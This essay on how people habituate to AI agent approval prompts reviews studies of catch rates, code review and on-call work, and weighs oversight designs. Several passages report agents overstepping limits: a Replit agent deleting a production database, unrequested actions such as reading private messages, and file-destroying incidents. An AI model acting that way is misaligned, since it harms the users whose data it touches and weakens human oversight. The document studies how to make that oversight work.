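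Suppose an engineer sees 60 routine approval prompts in a week, and then the agent asks in the same frame to delete the database. Generalization predicts that she is more likely to approve the deletion than if it had been the first prompt of the week. Researchers could compare engineers in these two conditions with a third group, who would see the 60 routine prompts and then the deletion request in a different frame. If habituation to the frame is the cause, the third group should catch the request more often than engineers who see it in the usual frame. Researchers could also vary the wording, since a command that begins like a routine restart may get less attention even in a new frame.

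A change of context might restore some attention. If the engineer handles one evening's prompts in a chat app instead of her usual terminal, Wagner's theory predicts that she will read them more closely, while dual-process theory predicts no difference. A test of this should recruit engineers who already use the chat app for other work, so that its novelty can't explain the result. Wagner's theory also implies that a day of working in the terminal *without* prompts should restore more attention than a day off.

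Dishabituation predicts that an engineer will read a log request more carefully if a loud pager alarm goes off just before it. The tenth alarm of the week should have a weaker effect than the first. Planted tests should also weaken with repetition if they work by startling people, but their effect should last longer if they work by teaching people about risk. To compare these two explanations, researchers could measure the catch rate a few minutes after a test and again the next day, for both the first test and the tenth.

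Long-term habituation predicts that when the engineer is next on call, three weeks later, she will start out less attentive to approval prompts than a colleague who has never used the agent.

Researchers testing predictions about attention should compare each engineer with herself, because people differ widely. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers and found that differences between people explained 28 percent of the variation in how much autonomy they gave their agents, compared with only 2 percent for differences between kinds of work.

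### The week in numbers

The model from the app-store experiment gives a rough idea of how large these effects could be. For prompts that always look the same, the log-odds of refusing a forbidden request after n prompts are 2.082 − 0.027n. For prompts whose appearance varies, Vance and colleagues estimated that the log-odds start 0.238 higher and fall by 0.015 less per prompt. After 60 varied prompts they are therefore

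2.082 + 0.238 − (0.027 − 0.015) × 60 = 1.60

which corresponds to a probability of 83 percent. The table applies the model to the request to delete the database.

| What came before the request | Log-odds of refusal | Probability of refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 60 identical-looking prompts | 0.46 | 61% |
| 30 identical-looking prompts | 1.27 | 78% |
| 60 prompts with varied appearance | 1.60 | 83% |
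| 60 identical-looking prompts, then a day's break | 1.25 | 78% |

In this model, halving the number of prompts has about the same effect as waiting a day. The figure for varied prompts may make them look slightly better than they are, because their higher starting point (0.238, with a standard error of 0.334) could easily be due to chance. Without that higher starting point, the probability would be 80 percent.

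The estimate for the break should be read with more caution because the model adds the same 0.787 to the log-odds after any break of a day or more, however little attention had been lost. For Tuesday morning, after only twelve prompts, the model would give a 93 percent chance of refusal, higher than the 89 percent for Monday's first prompt. Recovery should bring attention back toward its starting level without exceeding it.

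Even a real difference between 61 and 78 percent would be hard to detect. If each engineer saw one planted request, a study would need about 115 engineers in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it.

These percentages shouldn't be used as forecasts for engineers. The experiment's participants were students who knew which four permissions to refuse, and every line in a warning came from a list of 17, so a student could soon have seen them all. Engineers have no list of commands to refuse, and the same deletion can be routine on one server and disastrous on another. The students also saw fewer than five warnings a day, and more than a third of these contained a forbidden permission, compared with one dangerous request in 61 here. A student who refused an app could pick another from the same page, whereas an engineer who refuses a command may have to fix the outage herself.

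Some of these differences would raise an engineer's catch rate and others would lower it, but the model's starting rate is almost certainly too high. Anthropic's testers caught only about 17 percent of dangerous commands even early in a session, compared with 89 percent in the model. Each effect may have the same direction in engineers, but probably not the same size.

### Design choices and the properties behind them

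Each common remedy for inattentive approval relies on one or two of these properties and tends to fail when they no longer help.

| Design choice | Property it relies on | Main cost | Likely failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer prompts | Attention falls with each repetition | Writing and maintaining rules | A rule lets a dangerous action run unseen |
| Approval of a whole plan | Fewer repetitions, and each plan looks different | A longer text to read, before the details are known | The agent departs from the plan |
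| Separate look and action for irreversible steps | Stimulus specificity | Someone has to classify the steps, and each takes more effort to approve | The special prompt becomes common, or a dangerous step gets the ordinary one |
| Rotation of reviewers | Spontaneous recovery | More trained people, and handovers | The next reviewer is habituated too, or doesn't know the background |
| Planted tests | Dishabituation, though learning probably matters more | Time spent on false requests | People learn to recognize the tests |

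#### Fewer prompts

Cutting prompts helps only if it lets few dangerous commands run unprompted. If a standing rule removes half of the engineer's prompts but also lets a share q of dangerous commands run without asking, the model's figures imply that she would refuse 78 percent of the dangerous commands that reached her. Her overall catch rate would be 0.78 × (1 − q), which beats the 61 percent she catches without the rule only if q is below about 0.21. A rule that allows reading ordinary logs should easily meet that condition, but one that allows all shell commands would fail it.

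*PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a system for running scientific workflows with agents, and it has sensible rules for when they need approval. Agents can read logs and edit files in the user's project folders without asking. They always need approval to write anywhere else in the home directory, partly because an agent could otherwise change its own permission settings.

Wang and colleagues point out that each click on "always allow" widens what an agent may do, and that no existing tool has a systematic way to narrow it again. In July 2025, an agent from the coding platform Replit deleted a production database, which they attribute to a configuration that gave the agent too much access. A sandbox, an isolated environment in which the agent can do little damage, is a safer way to avoid many prompts, but Anthropic calls it high-maintenance because each new capability needs configuring.

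Some tools might try to learn the rules from a user's past approvals. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They advise against treating repeated approvals as stable preferences, because these may reflect fatigue. If a tool created a permanent rule after ten approvals in a row, a user who was inattentive for one afternoon could give the agent lasting permissions without meaning to.

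*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) shows that fewer prompts don't guarantee better decisions. In its experiment, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages. One group decided whether to approve each action. Another group first set four standing rules, for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. The rules reduced the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but the group that set them blocked 40 percent of the unrequested actions, while the group that decided on every action blocked 60 percent.

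The rules let few of those actions through. People set 114 of the 140 rules to "ask", and they explicitly approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that ran. If repetition were the main problem, the group with fewer prompts should have looked at them more carefully. But the experiment is a weak test of habituation, because participants spent only about two minutes on decisions for the whole day, and Yan recruited some of the people with standing rules later, without random assignment. Perhaps setting rules made people feel they had already dealt with the risk.

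#### Approving a plan

The agent could ask the engineer once, on Friday, to approve a plan for freeing disk space instead of asking at each step. The engineer would see fewer prompts, and plans differ more from one another than log requests do. According to Anthropic, Claude Code users reject 39 percent of plans but only 3 percent of individual requests. That suggests they read plans more closely, although many may reject a plan to improve it rather than because they see a danger.

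"Delete old copies" would look harmless in a plan, and the agent's mistake about the database might appear only when it chooses which disk to delete. The agent therefore needs to ask again when it departs from the plan or reaches a step it can't undo. Among the developers Wu and colleagues surveyed, 59 percent of those who had intervened because an agent changed too much wanted it to check in when it departed from the plan, compared with 34 percent of the others.

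The buttons may need to change as well. An engineer who refuses to delete one disk may still want the agent to free space some other way, or may want it to stop altogether. Salerno and colleagues recommend letting users distinguish refusing a single action from rejecting the whole approach.

#### A separate look and action

If deleting a database required typing its name in a frame used for nothing else, the engineer would see that frame once that week. She would have no chance to habituate to it directly, and the unfamiliar act of typing would interrupt her habit of clicking "approve". The 2025 experiments by Vance and colleagues support both the separate frame and the typed name.

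The hard part is deciding which commands get the special frame. Yan tested a language model that classified tools by their descriptions, and it failed to stop 14 percent of the tools in a category that the user had blocked. If a classifier for irreversible commands did equally badly, about one irreversible command in seven would appear in the ordinary frame. By then, the engineer might have learned that the ordinary frame means a request is safe, and she would check the command even less carefully than if there were no special frame.

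The company can also make the step reversible. If the system keeps deleted disks for a week, engineers can undo the mistake in an hour without losing the data, and preventing data loss no longer depends on the prompt. The developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues seem to want this kind of protection. In more than half of their answers about what would persuade them to give agents more autonomy, they asked for agents whose actions are limited, observable, or reversible.

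#### Rotation

If two engineers alternate days, each will have seen about 30 prompts by Friday evening, and the model gives a 78 percent chance of refusal. This is the same benefit as cutting half the prompts, but an engineer still sees every command. By the end of the second week, each will have seen about 60 prompts, so rotation mainly delays the decline unless the days off restore a good deal of attention.

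Days away from the agent's prompts may restore little of the second engineer's attention if she spends them approving similar-looking prompts from her own coding agent. She also might not know that the database is now on the disk the agent wants to delete. A reviewer from another team would be less habituated than she is, but would know even less about the servers.

#### Planted tests

Planted tests can help even if they cause no dishabituation, because they make dangerous requests more common. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous, the reviewer in the earlier signal detection example (d′ = 3) will miss 79 percent of the dangerous ones. If planted requests raise the share to one in 20, the reviewer will miss 30 percent and will refuse 0.7 percent of safe requests, up from almost none. For the on-call engineer, that would take about three tests in a week of 60 prompts.

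The calculation assumes that tests look exactly like real dangers. If the planted commands always name the same imaginary server, the engineer can catch every one and still approve the real deletion. The company also has to make sure an approved test never runs, and tell the engineer soon afterwards that it was a test, or she may waste an hour investigating it.

Telling people about past incidents would be easier, but may not be enough. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 70 percent of developers who knew of security or privacy problems with agents often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43 percent of the others. The knowledge may not have made them careless, since people who rely heavily on agents may both hear of more incidents and approve more. However, the difference remained when the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents.

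### Where the analogy is weak

#### New content in each prompt

Strictly speaking, people habituate to a stimulus that repeats, but an agent can propose a command that nobody has seen before. New commands could slow the decline in attention, as unpredictable sequences did for the chicks in Dissegna's experiments. But they could also teach the engineer that new text rarely matters, as seems to have happened to people who ignored the changing status field in the experiments by Bravo-Lillo and colleagues. Researchers could test this by showing one group the same few commands all week and another group a new command each time, in identical frames. If the second group's attention falls just as quickly, the repeated frame is enough to cause the decline.

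#### The need for expert judgment

Most laboratory warnings state the danger, so a person who reads them knows what to do, but an approval prompt may contain no sign of danger. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request to run a setup script. The command looks routine, but approving it lets any code in the script run. Uninformative prompts were a factor in 31 of the 290 reports the paper analyzes.

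scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* describes a browser game whose players had the same difficulty. They most often missed a command that ran a data-stealing script with a familiar name, even though the log above the prompt showed what the script did.

Attention therefore limits the catch rate only in part. If the engineer reads a share a of the dangerous requests, recognizes the danger in a share r of those, and approves the rest, then

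catch rate = a × r

Suppose an engineer reads 60 percent of approval prompts and recognizes 40 percent of the dangers in the ones she reads. She will catch 24 percent of all the dangers. A remedy for habituation can raise only the share of prompts she reads. If it raises that share to 90 percent, she will catch 36 percent. If the prompts instead show what each command would destroy, and she then recognizes 80 percent of the dangers she reads about, she will catch 48 percent while still reading 60 percent of the prompts.

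#### A reward for approving

Habituation needs no reward, but approving an agent's request brings an immediate one because the work continues. Refusing usually means writing an explanation or doing the job by hand. An engineer may therefore be learning to approve requests while also learning to ignore the prompts. Her reason to approve is especially strong during a 3 a.m. outage.

A night's rest should reduce habituation but hardly change a learned habit of approving. If the engineer reads for longer on Tuesday morning than on Monday evening but catches no more planted requests, lost attention is probably not the main reason she approves them.

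Researchers could also change the reward without changing the prompts. For half of the engineers, the agent would stop until they answered, as most agents do. For the other half, it would work on another part of the job while waiting. Both groups would see the same prompts equally often, so habituation alone predicts that they would catch dangerous requests at the same rate. If the engineers whose agent kept working refused more of those requests, the pressure to let the work continue must explain some of the approvals.

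## What has been measured when people approve agent actions

Anthropic has published more data on approval prompts than anyone else. In March 2026, it reported that users accepted 93 percent of Claude Code's prompts. In August, when it announced that an automatic check would replace most prompts, it reported 97 percent. It also reported a study of how often people refuse a dangerous command. Other researchers have studied code reviews, run smaller experiments and asked developers about their habits.

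### Approval rates in everyday use

The rise from 93 to 97 percent may have causes other than habituation. The two figures may cover different users and different versions of the agent, and a better agent proposes fewer commands that deserve refusal. The approval rate is also a poor measure of how often people catch dangerous commands. If one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous, refusing all the dangerous commands instead of approving them all lowers the approval rate by only 0.1 percentage points.

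Many users have also turned off some or all prompts. Anthropic found that by June 2026, 49.5 percent of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. Five percent allowed any shell command, and another 43 percent allowed interpreters such as Python, which can run almost anything. The share of users with such rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. A quarter of interactive sessions started with prompts switched off.

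Developers who are tired of prompts can turn them off, unlike Sharpless's cats, which couldn't turn off the tone. Those developers then no longer count toward the approval rate, and it's hard to know whether this makes the 97 percent too high or too low. Impatient users probably turn prompts off first, which would lower the approval rate among those who keep them on. But broad rules that approve commands automatically also keep some of the commands most worth refusing from reaching a prompt, which would raise the rate.

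Users reject plans much more often than prompts, which resembles stimulus specificity, but they may reject a plan just to get a better one. To compare attention to plans and prompts, researchers would have to plant the same danger in both.

### One planted command per tester

Anthropic directly measured how often people catch a dangerous command in a permission prompt. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for what they understood to be a coding study. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them but not what the vendor was measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded the tester's answer.

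Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused the command, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 12 to 16 percent. Testers who saw the command early in a session refused it about 17 percent of the time, compared with about 5 percent for those who had already seen 50 or more prompts.

The fall in the refusal rate from 17 to 5 percent during the session accounts for few of the misses. If every tester had done as well as the early group, about 179 would have refused the command instead of 143. That would have prevented about 36 of the 910 misses, or 4 percent.

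#### Why testers missed so much from the start

Some testers may have been habituated before the study began. Anyone who had used coding agents at work could have approved thousands of similar prompts, and long-term habituation would carry over into the study. Researchers could test this by comparing experienced users with people who had never seen an approval prompt.

The rarity of dangerous prompts could also explain many of the early misses. In the signal detection model described earlier, suppose one prompt in 50 is dangerous and a reviewer tries to make as few errors as possible. If dangerous commands are fairly hard to tell from safe ones (d′ = 2), the reviewer misses 83 percent of them, the same share that the early group missed. If they are easier to tell apart (d′ = 3), the reviewer misses 42 percent. The testers didn't know how common dangerous prompts were, but if they had seen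 few or none before, they had little reason to expect one.

The participants also worked in a test environment rather than on their own projects. Like the role-players in the online-banking experiment, they may have taken more risks than people with something to lose. A developer whose own files are at risk might do better than 13.6 percent.

Some commands may have been hard to recognize as dangerous, although Anthropic calls all of them clearly dangerous. Anthropic ran the same 1,053 commands through its automatic check, which blocked 937 of them. Testers refused 15 percent of the blocked commands (137 of 937) but only 5 percent of those the check allowed (6 of 116), a gap that is unlikely to be due to chance (p ≈ 0.005). The commands that the check missed therefore seem to have been harder for people to recognize too.

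#### Whether the decline is habituation

Each tester met only one planted command, so the figures of 17 and 5 percent come from different people. The comparison would be fair if the vendor chose the command's position at random. If the vendor instead planted it after a fixed time, the testers who had already seen 50 prompts would mostly be those who answered fastest, and they could have done worse even if nobody's attention had changed.

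Anthropic doesn't give the size of the late group, the testers who met the command after 50 prompts. If the catch rate in the middle of a session was between 5 and 17 percent, the averages imply that this group had at most about 300 testers, and that only about 15 of them refused the command. Even if it had just 100, the confidence interval for its catch rate would run from about 2 to 11 percent, so the difference from the early group is probably real.

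The automatic check's block rate stayed the same regardless of session length, so the late commands were probably no harder to recognize than the early ones.

The testers may have been tired after writing code and answering 50 prompts, and the study had no control for fatigue like the duck in the 2019 experiment. They may also have come to trust the agent after dozens of harmless commands, or become eager to finish.

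The decline is about as large as the app-store experiment would predict. A fall from 17 to 5 percent lowers the log-odds of refusal by 1.36, and in the model by Vance and colleagues, 50 warnings lower them by 1.35. The match is partly luck, because Anthropic's percentages are rounded and the average number of prompts in each group is unknown. The testers also saw their prompts in one session, while the students took about two weeks to see 50 warnings. Still, the match suggests that the testers differed from the students mainly in their starting catch rate.

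#### A study in support of a product

Anthropic published these results to justify making its automatic check, called auto mode, the default. The software developer Simon Willison quotes Anthropic's Cat Wu as predicting, before the article appeared, that the risks would be "far lower than the average human reviewer". A vendor recorded the answers, but a low human catch rate supported Anthropic's case, and the comparison favored the software in several ways.

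Auto mode blocked 89 percent of the commands, but Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers refused harmless ones. In March, Anthropic found that auto mode missed 17 percent of 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped its instructions, compared with 11 percent in the tester study. The company said at the time that replacing careful manual approval with auto mode would arguably be a step backward. The August study instead compared auto mode with typical approval, which may be more realistic but doesn't show what a careful reviewer would catch.

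Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded how much harm each session contained and whether the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, appeared in 6.3 percent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode and may have used the two for different work, so this is better evidence that manual approval lets harm through than that auto mode prevents it.

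### Prompts that hide the danger

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who allows an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent builds a file from the raw invoice rows and then asks to send it to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are both allowed and the filename looks ordinary, so only the file's history shows that it came from the raw rows.

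In one experiment, 80 volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them harmful. One group of 20 saw a conventional prompt with a short description. The other three groups saw either more information or the same information arranged differently.

| What the prompt contained | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55% | 92% | 16 s |
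| Exact details of the action | 43% | 90% | 23 s |
| Details, the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps | 33% | 88% | 39 s |
| The same facts, arranged around the action's overall effect | 24% | 86% | 33 s |

People with the conventional prompt typically spent 16 seconds on a decision but approved more than half of the harmful requests. With only twelve requests, they had little time to habituate, and harmful requests were common, so missing information is the more likely cause of most of these errors.

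The fuller prompts made people somewhat more cautious, since they also approved fewer harmless requests, but they also helped people tell harmful requests from harmless ones. The signal detection measure d′ rises from about 1.3 with the short description to 1.8 with the prompt arranged around the effect. Most of this gain came from adding information. The benefit of rearranging it is uncertain, because after adjustment the last two groups differed by 7.9 percentage points, with a 95 percent interval from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase.

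Yan's experiment also suggests that what a prompt asks for matters more than how many prompts people see. Of the 34 people who were asked to approve or refuse each action, 30 let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had asked it to do, but only 7 let it post publicly that the user was traveling. Both requests used the same frame in the same session. Many people probably considered the call helpful, so approving it was not necessarily a lapse of attention.

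Yan also tested a group of 44 people for whom a model automatically approved eight harmless actions. This left them with ten prompts instead of 18, seven of them for actions that went beyond the user's instructions. If repeated prompts or the rarity of unrequested actions caused most of the misses, this group should have done better. They approved 46 percent of the unrequested actions, compared with 40 percent among people who saw all 18 prompts, a difference that could be due to chance. They also spent longer on each prompt, about 12 seconds instead of 8, perhaps because they didn't see the harmless actions they would have approved quickly.

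Catch rates in these two experiments were 45 percent with the conventional prompt and 60 percent for the participants in Yan's experiment who decided on every action, both much higher than in Anthropic's study. Dangerous requests were far more common in the experiments, which should make them easier to catch, and judging requests was the participants' main task rather than an interruption. The studies differ in too many other ways to show how much each factor contributed.

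### Four hundred reviewers of agent-written code

The longest record of individual behavior comes from code review. An agent can submit finished work as a pull request, a proposed set of changes that a person reviews before it becomes part of the project. Yu and colleagues analyzed 11,429 reviews of agents' pull requests from 2025, covering about seven months of activity in public projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. Each of the 400 reviewers had reviewed at least ten of these requests.

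Yu and colleagues sorted the reviews by how many the reviewer had already done and divided them into ten equal groups. Approval rose from 27.9 percent in the first group to 42.4 percent in the last, while requests for changes fell from 11.2 to 5.6 percent. The remaining reviews contained comments without a verdict, so most of the rise came from reviewers approving instead of only commenting. Between the earlier and later halves of each person's reviews, approval rose from 30.1 to 36.8 percent. Fifty-two percent of reviewers became more approving, and 28 percent became less so.

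Reviewers also wrote 22 percent fewer comments on specific lines of code, with the average falling from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. Reviewers whose approval rate rose most tended to be those whose comments fell most (a correlation of −0.56). Yu and colleagues argue that people who had merely gained justified trust would approve more but inspect just as closely, so they favor habituation as the explanation.

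But counting comments doesn't measure how closely people inspect the code. Reviewers comment mostly when they find a problem, so better code would attract fewer comments even from someone who reads every line. Part of the correlation also arises because a reviewer who approves a change has less to explain than one who objects to it. To measure inspection, researchers would need to know how long reviewers spent reading, or how many planted bugs they found.

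#### Better code, better instructions or a backlog

All four of the main agents in the study were updated during 2025, so the code they wrote may have improved. Yu and colleagues tried to separate experience from the passage of time by fitting a model for each reviewer, and found that approval was associated with experience rather than with the date. But the two are hard to tell apart for a typical reviewer with 17 reviews, since each new review also comes later than the last. The size of the proposed changes stayed about the same, but size is a poor measure of quality.

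As reviewers gain experience, they could also get better code from the same agent, which would give them good reason to approve more of it. In many projects, the people who review an agent's work may also assign it, so they can learn which tasks the agent does well and how to describe them.

Among people who reviewed code from several agents, approval rose by 9.4 percentage points for Codex, 9.8 for Copilot and 8.7 for Devin. These similar rises could reflect habituation that generalizes from one agent's code to another's, but they could also reflect better code, because all of these agents were improving. The analysis included only 75 pairs of a reviewer and an agent, ten of them for a fourth agent, Cursor, for which approval fell. In the larger analysis of all repeat reviewers, the rises varied more. Approval rose by 9.1 points for Copilot, 3.8 for Devin and 1.8 for Codex, though the last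 two rises could be due to chance.

Reviewers approved agent requests more often in June 2025 than in January, but approved human requests in the same projects less often. In January, they approved 31 percent of agent requests and 38 percent of human ones. By June, the rate for human requests had fallen to 29 percent, about ten points below the rate for agent requests. Stimulus specificity could explain why a decline in scrutiny of agent code did not extend to human code, but not why approval of human code fell. If developers were giving their simpler tasks to agents, the remaining human requests would have been harder on average, which could explain the fall.

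The median time between opening a request and reviewing it rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, although habituation by itself predicts faster answers. Most of that time is probably waiting, so Yu and colleagues suggest that requests stayed longer in the queue while people spent less time reviewing them. A growing backlog could cause both, because reviewers with many requests waiting have to hurry. But reviewers were not clearly more likely to approve after a longer delay, and nobody recorded how long they spent reading.

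The study therefore shows that behavior changed over months of experience, but habituation is only one of several plausible causes. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not directly measure code quality, so it is unclear whether the extra approvals were mistakes.

#### A code change and a prompt

Code review is also a poor proxy for the approval prompt. A reviewer can take an hour, run the tests and discuss the change with colleagues, and the agent can keep working in the meantime. A bad change may still get caught after approval, before anyone uses it, whereas a command starts as soon as the user approves it.

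Reviews also repeat much more slowly than approval prompts. A reviewer who does 17 reviews in seven months has many days between them, so spontaneous recovery should restore much of the lost attention. Someone using a coding agent can see 17 prompts in a morning. If habituation explains the results of Yu and colleagues, it should be stronger for prompts. If better code explains them instead, there is no reason to expect a similar change in how people answer prompts.

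Developers who carefully review an agent's code can still approve its actions without much scrutiny. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 105 of 202 developers said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents produced. Of these, 61 percent often approved at least one kind of agent action without close review, compared with 67 percent of the other developers, a difference that could easily be due to chance. However, developers who inspected line-by-line comparisons of code changes reported closer review of some risky actions, including destructive commands.

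### What developers report about their own approvals

In their October 2026 study, Salerno and colleagues asked 107 practitioners about permission requests. Of these, 34 percent said they had become less careful over time, 21 percent said they approved by default, and 48 percent said they read requests carefully. One interviewee's description closely matches habituation: "it's asking for similar permissions. So after that, I stopped caring."

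Other interviewees gave different reasons. One approved requests without much thought when rushing to deliver something, and another was bothered by having to click every ten seconds. Three paid less attention when the agent ran in a controlled environment, which may be a sensible use of their time. One had become more cautious after reading horror stories about agents, which is learning about risk rather than dishabituation.

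These answers suggest possible explanations but can't show how common each one is. The researchers think a third is probably an underestimate. The volunteers they recruited may also have had unusually strong opinions about permissions.

Self-reports may be least reliable about the requests that matter most. Seventy-seven percent of the practitioners said they checked requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more carefully, and 64 percent said the same about unexpected requests. A planted dangerous command should be unexpected, yet 86 percent of Anthropic's testers approved it. The two groups were in different situations, but the gap is large enough that a company shouldn't rely on its engineers' accounts of how carefully they review.

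In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 64 percent of developers said they often approved at least one of seven kinds of action without close review. For individual actions, the share ranged from 21 percent for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36 percent for using the internet or connected tools. Developers who let their agents work more independently also tended to review requests less closely. The 65 developers who worked on safety-critical systems, where a failure could hurt someone, reported approving six of the seven kinds of action without close review more often than the other developers did.

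People can pay less attention to prompts and still supervise an agent closely. Wu and colleagues cite records from millions of Claude Code sessions in which experienced users turned on automatic approval more often but also interrupted the agent more often. These users may have shifted their attention from individual prompts to the progress of the work. Measuring only their approval rate would not reveal such a shift.

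#### What incident reports can add

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined 290 public reports, from February 2024 to March 2026, of agents that destroyed, damaged or leaked files, or had flaws that would let them do so. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, users had let the agent act without asking for approval. The 105 also include the 31 reports of uninformative prompts mentioned earlier, and some reports belong to both groups.

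In the 80 reports with automatic approval, users saw no prompt that they could overlook. Repeated prompts may have led some of these users to turn prompts off, which would make habituation or annoyance an indirect cause. The uninformative prompts are more like the errors in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues.

The reports can't be used to estimate a catch rate, because people don't usually report dangerous commands they refused. The agent and its software are also blamed more often than the user. The model's mistakes were a factor in 168 reports, and failures of the software that controls its access were a factor in 218.

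### On-call work

There seems to be no published study of how often engineers approve or refuse an agent's actions during incident response. In the closest study, *Human-in-the-Loop Runbook Improvement with Agentic Support Automation*, D'Antonio and Xie (2025) followed an on-call team at Amazon Web Services for 17 weeks. Eight engineers took weekly turns handling problems with a data reporting service, and an agent helped with 232 tickets.

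The agent read the team's runbook (its written instructions for handling problems), searched the logs and posted a first assessment, typically within 36 seconds. Later in the study, it also reviewed resolved tickets and suggested improvements to the runbook. The engineers decided what to do. D'Antonio and Xie measured how long tickets took to resolve and how much the runbook changed. They did not report an approval rate for the agent's actions or a catch rate.

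The team's schedule would suit a study of habituation, though. With 232 tickets in 17 weeks, the engineer on call handled about 14 a week, then had seven weeks off call. If the agent had also asked for approval before acting, researchers could have compared each engineer's response times at the end of one turn with those at the start of the next. A team of eight is too small to estimate how often people catch rare dangers, but it might be enough to detect a large change in how long each engineer reads.

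*To Copilot and Beyond* (2026), a survey of 860 Microsoft developers by Choudhuri and colleagues, found that many welcomed help with diagnosing incidents, but respondents did not want an agent to repair live systems without human oversight. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. Manual approval may therefore last longest in on-call work, where nobody has measured how well it works.

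### Predictions without a test

No published study has tested for spontaneous recovery or potentiation with agent prompts. The makers of coding agents could look for both in a few weeks of response times from ordinary logs.

The effects of frequency and intensity are untested too. Anthropic's testers saw different numbers of prompts, but comparing them by number can't show whether 50 prompts in an hour have a different effect from 50 in a week. Hossain and colleagues changed the prompt's content but not how striking it looked. No one has tested whether continuing to show prompts to people who already approve them without reading delays the return of their attention.

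The evidence on generalization and stimulus specificity is only indirect. It comes from the higher rejection rate for plans and the reviews of code by different agents. Anthropic planted its dangerous commands in the ordinary prompt. If it had put half of them in a prompt that looked unfamiliar, the same 1,053 testers could have shown whether a new look restores attention after 50 prompts and how many early misses it prevents.

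Nobody has measured dishabituation either, or whether it weakens with repetition, since no study has interrupted a series of prompts with an unrelated alarm.

Long-term habituation may soon be easier to study. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, recent versions of Claude Code start in auto mode unless the user changes the setting. Auto mode returns to manual approval after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session, so many developers will now go days or weeks without seeing a prompt. If habituation lasts that long, they will still approve the next one quickly. A fair test would compare them with developers whose companies kept manual approval. It would also have to allow for the fact that a prompt after several blocked actions is a sign that something may be wrong.
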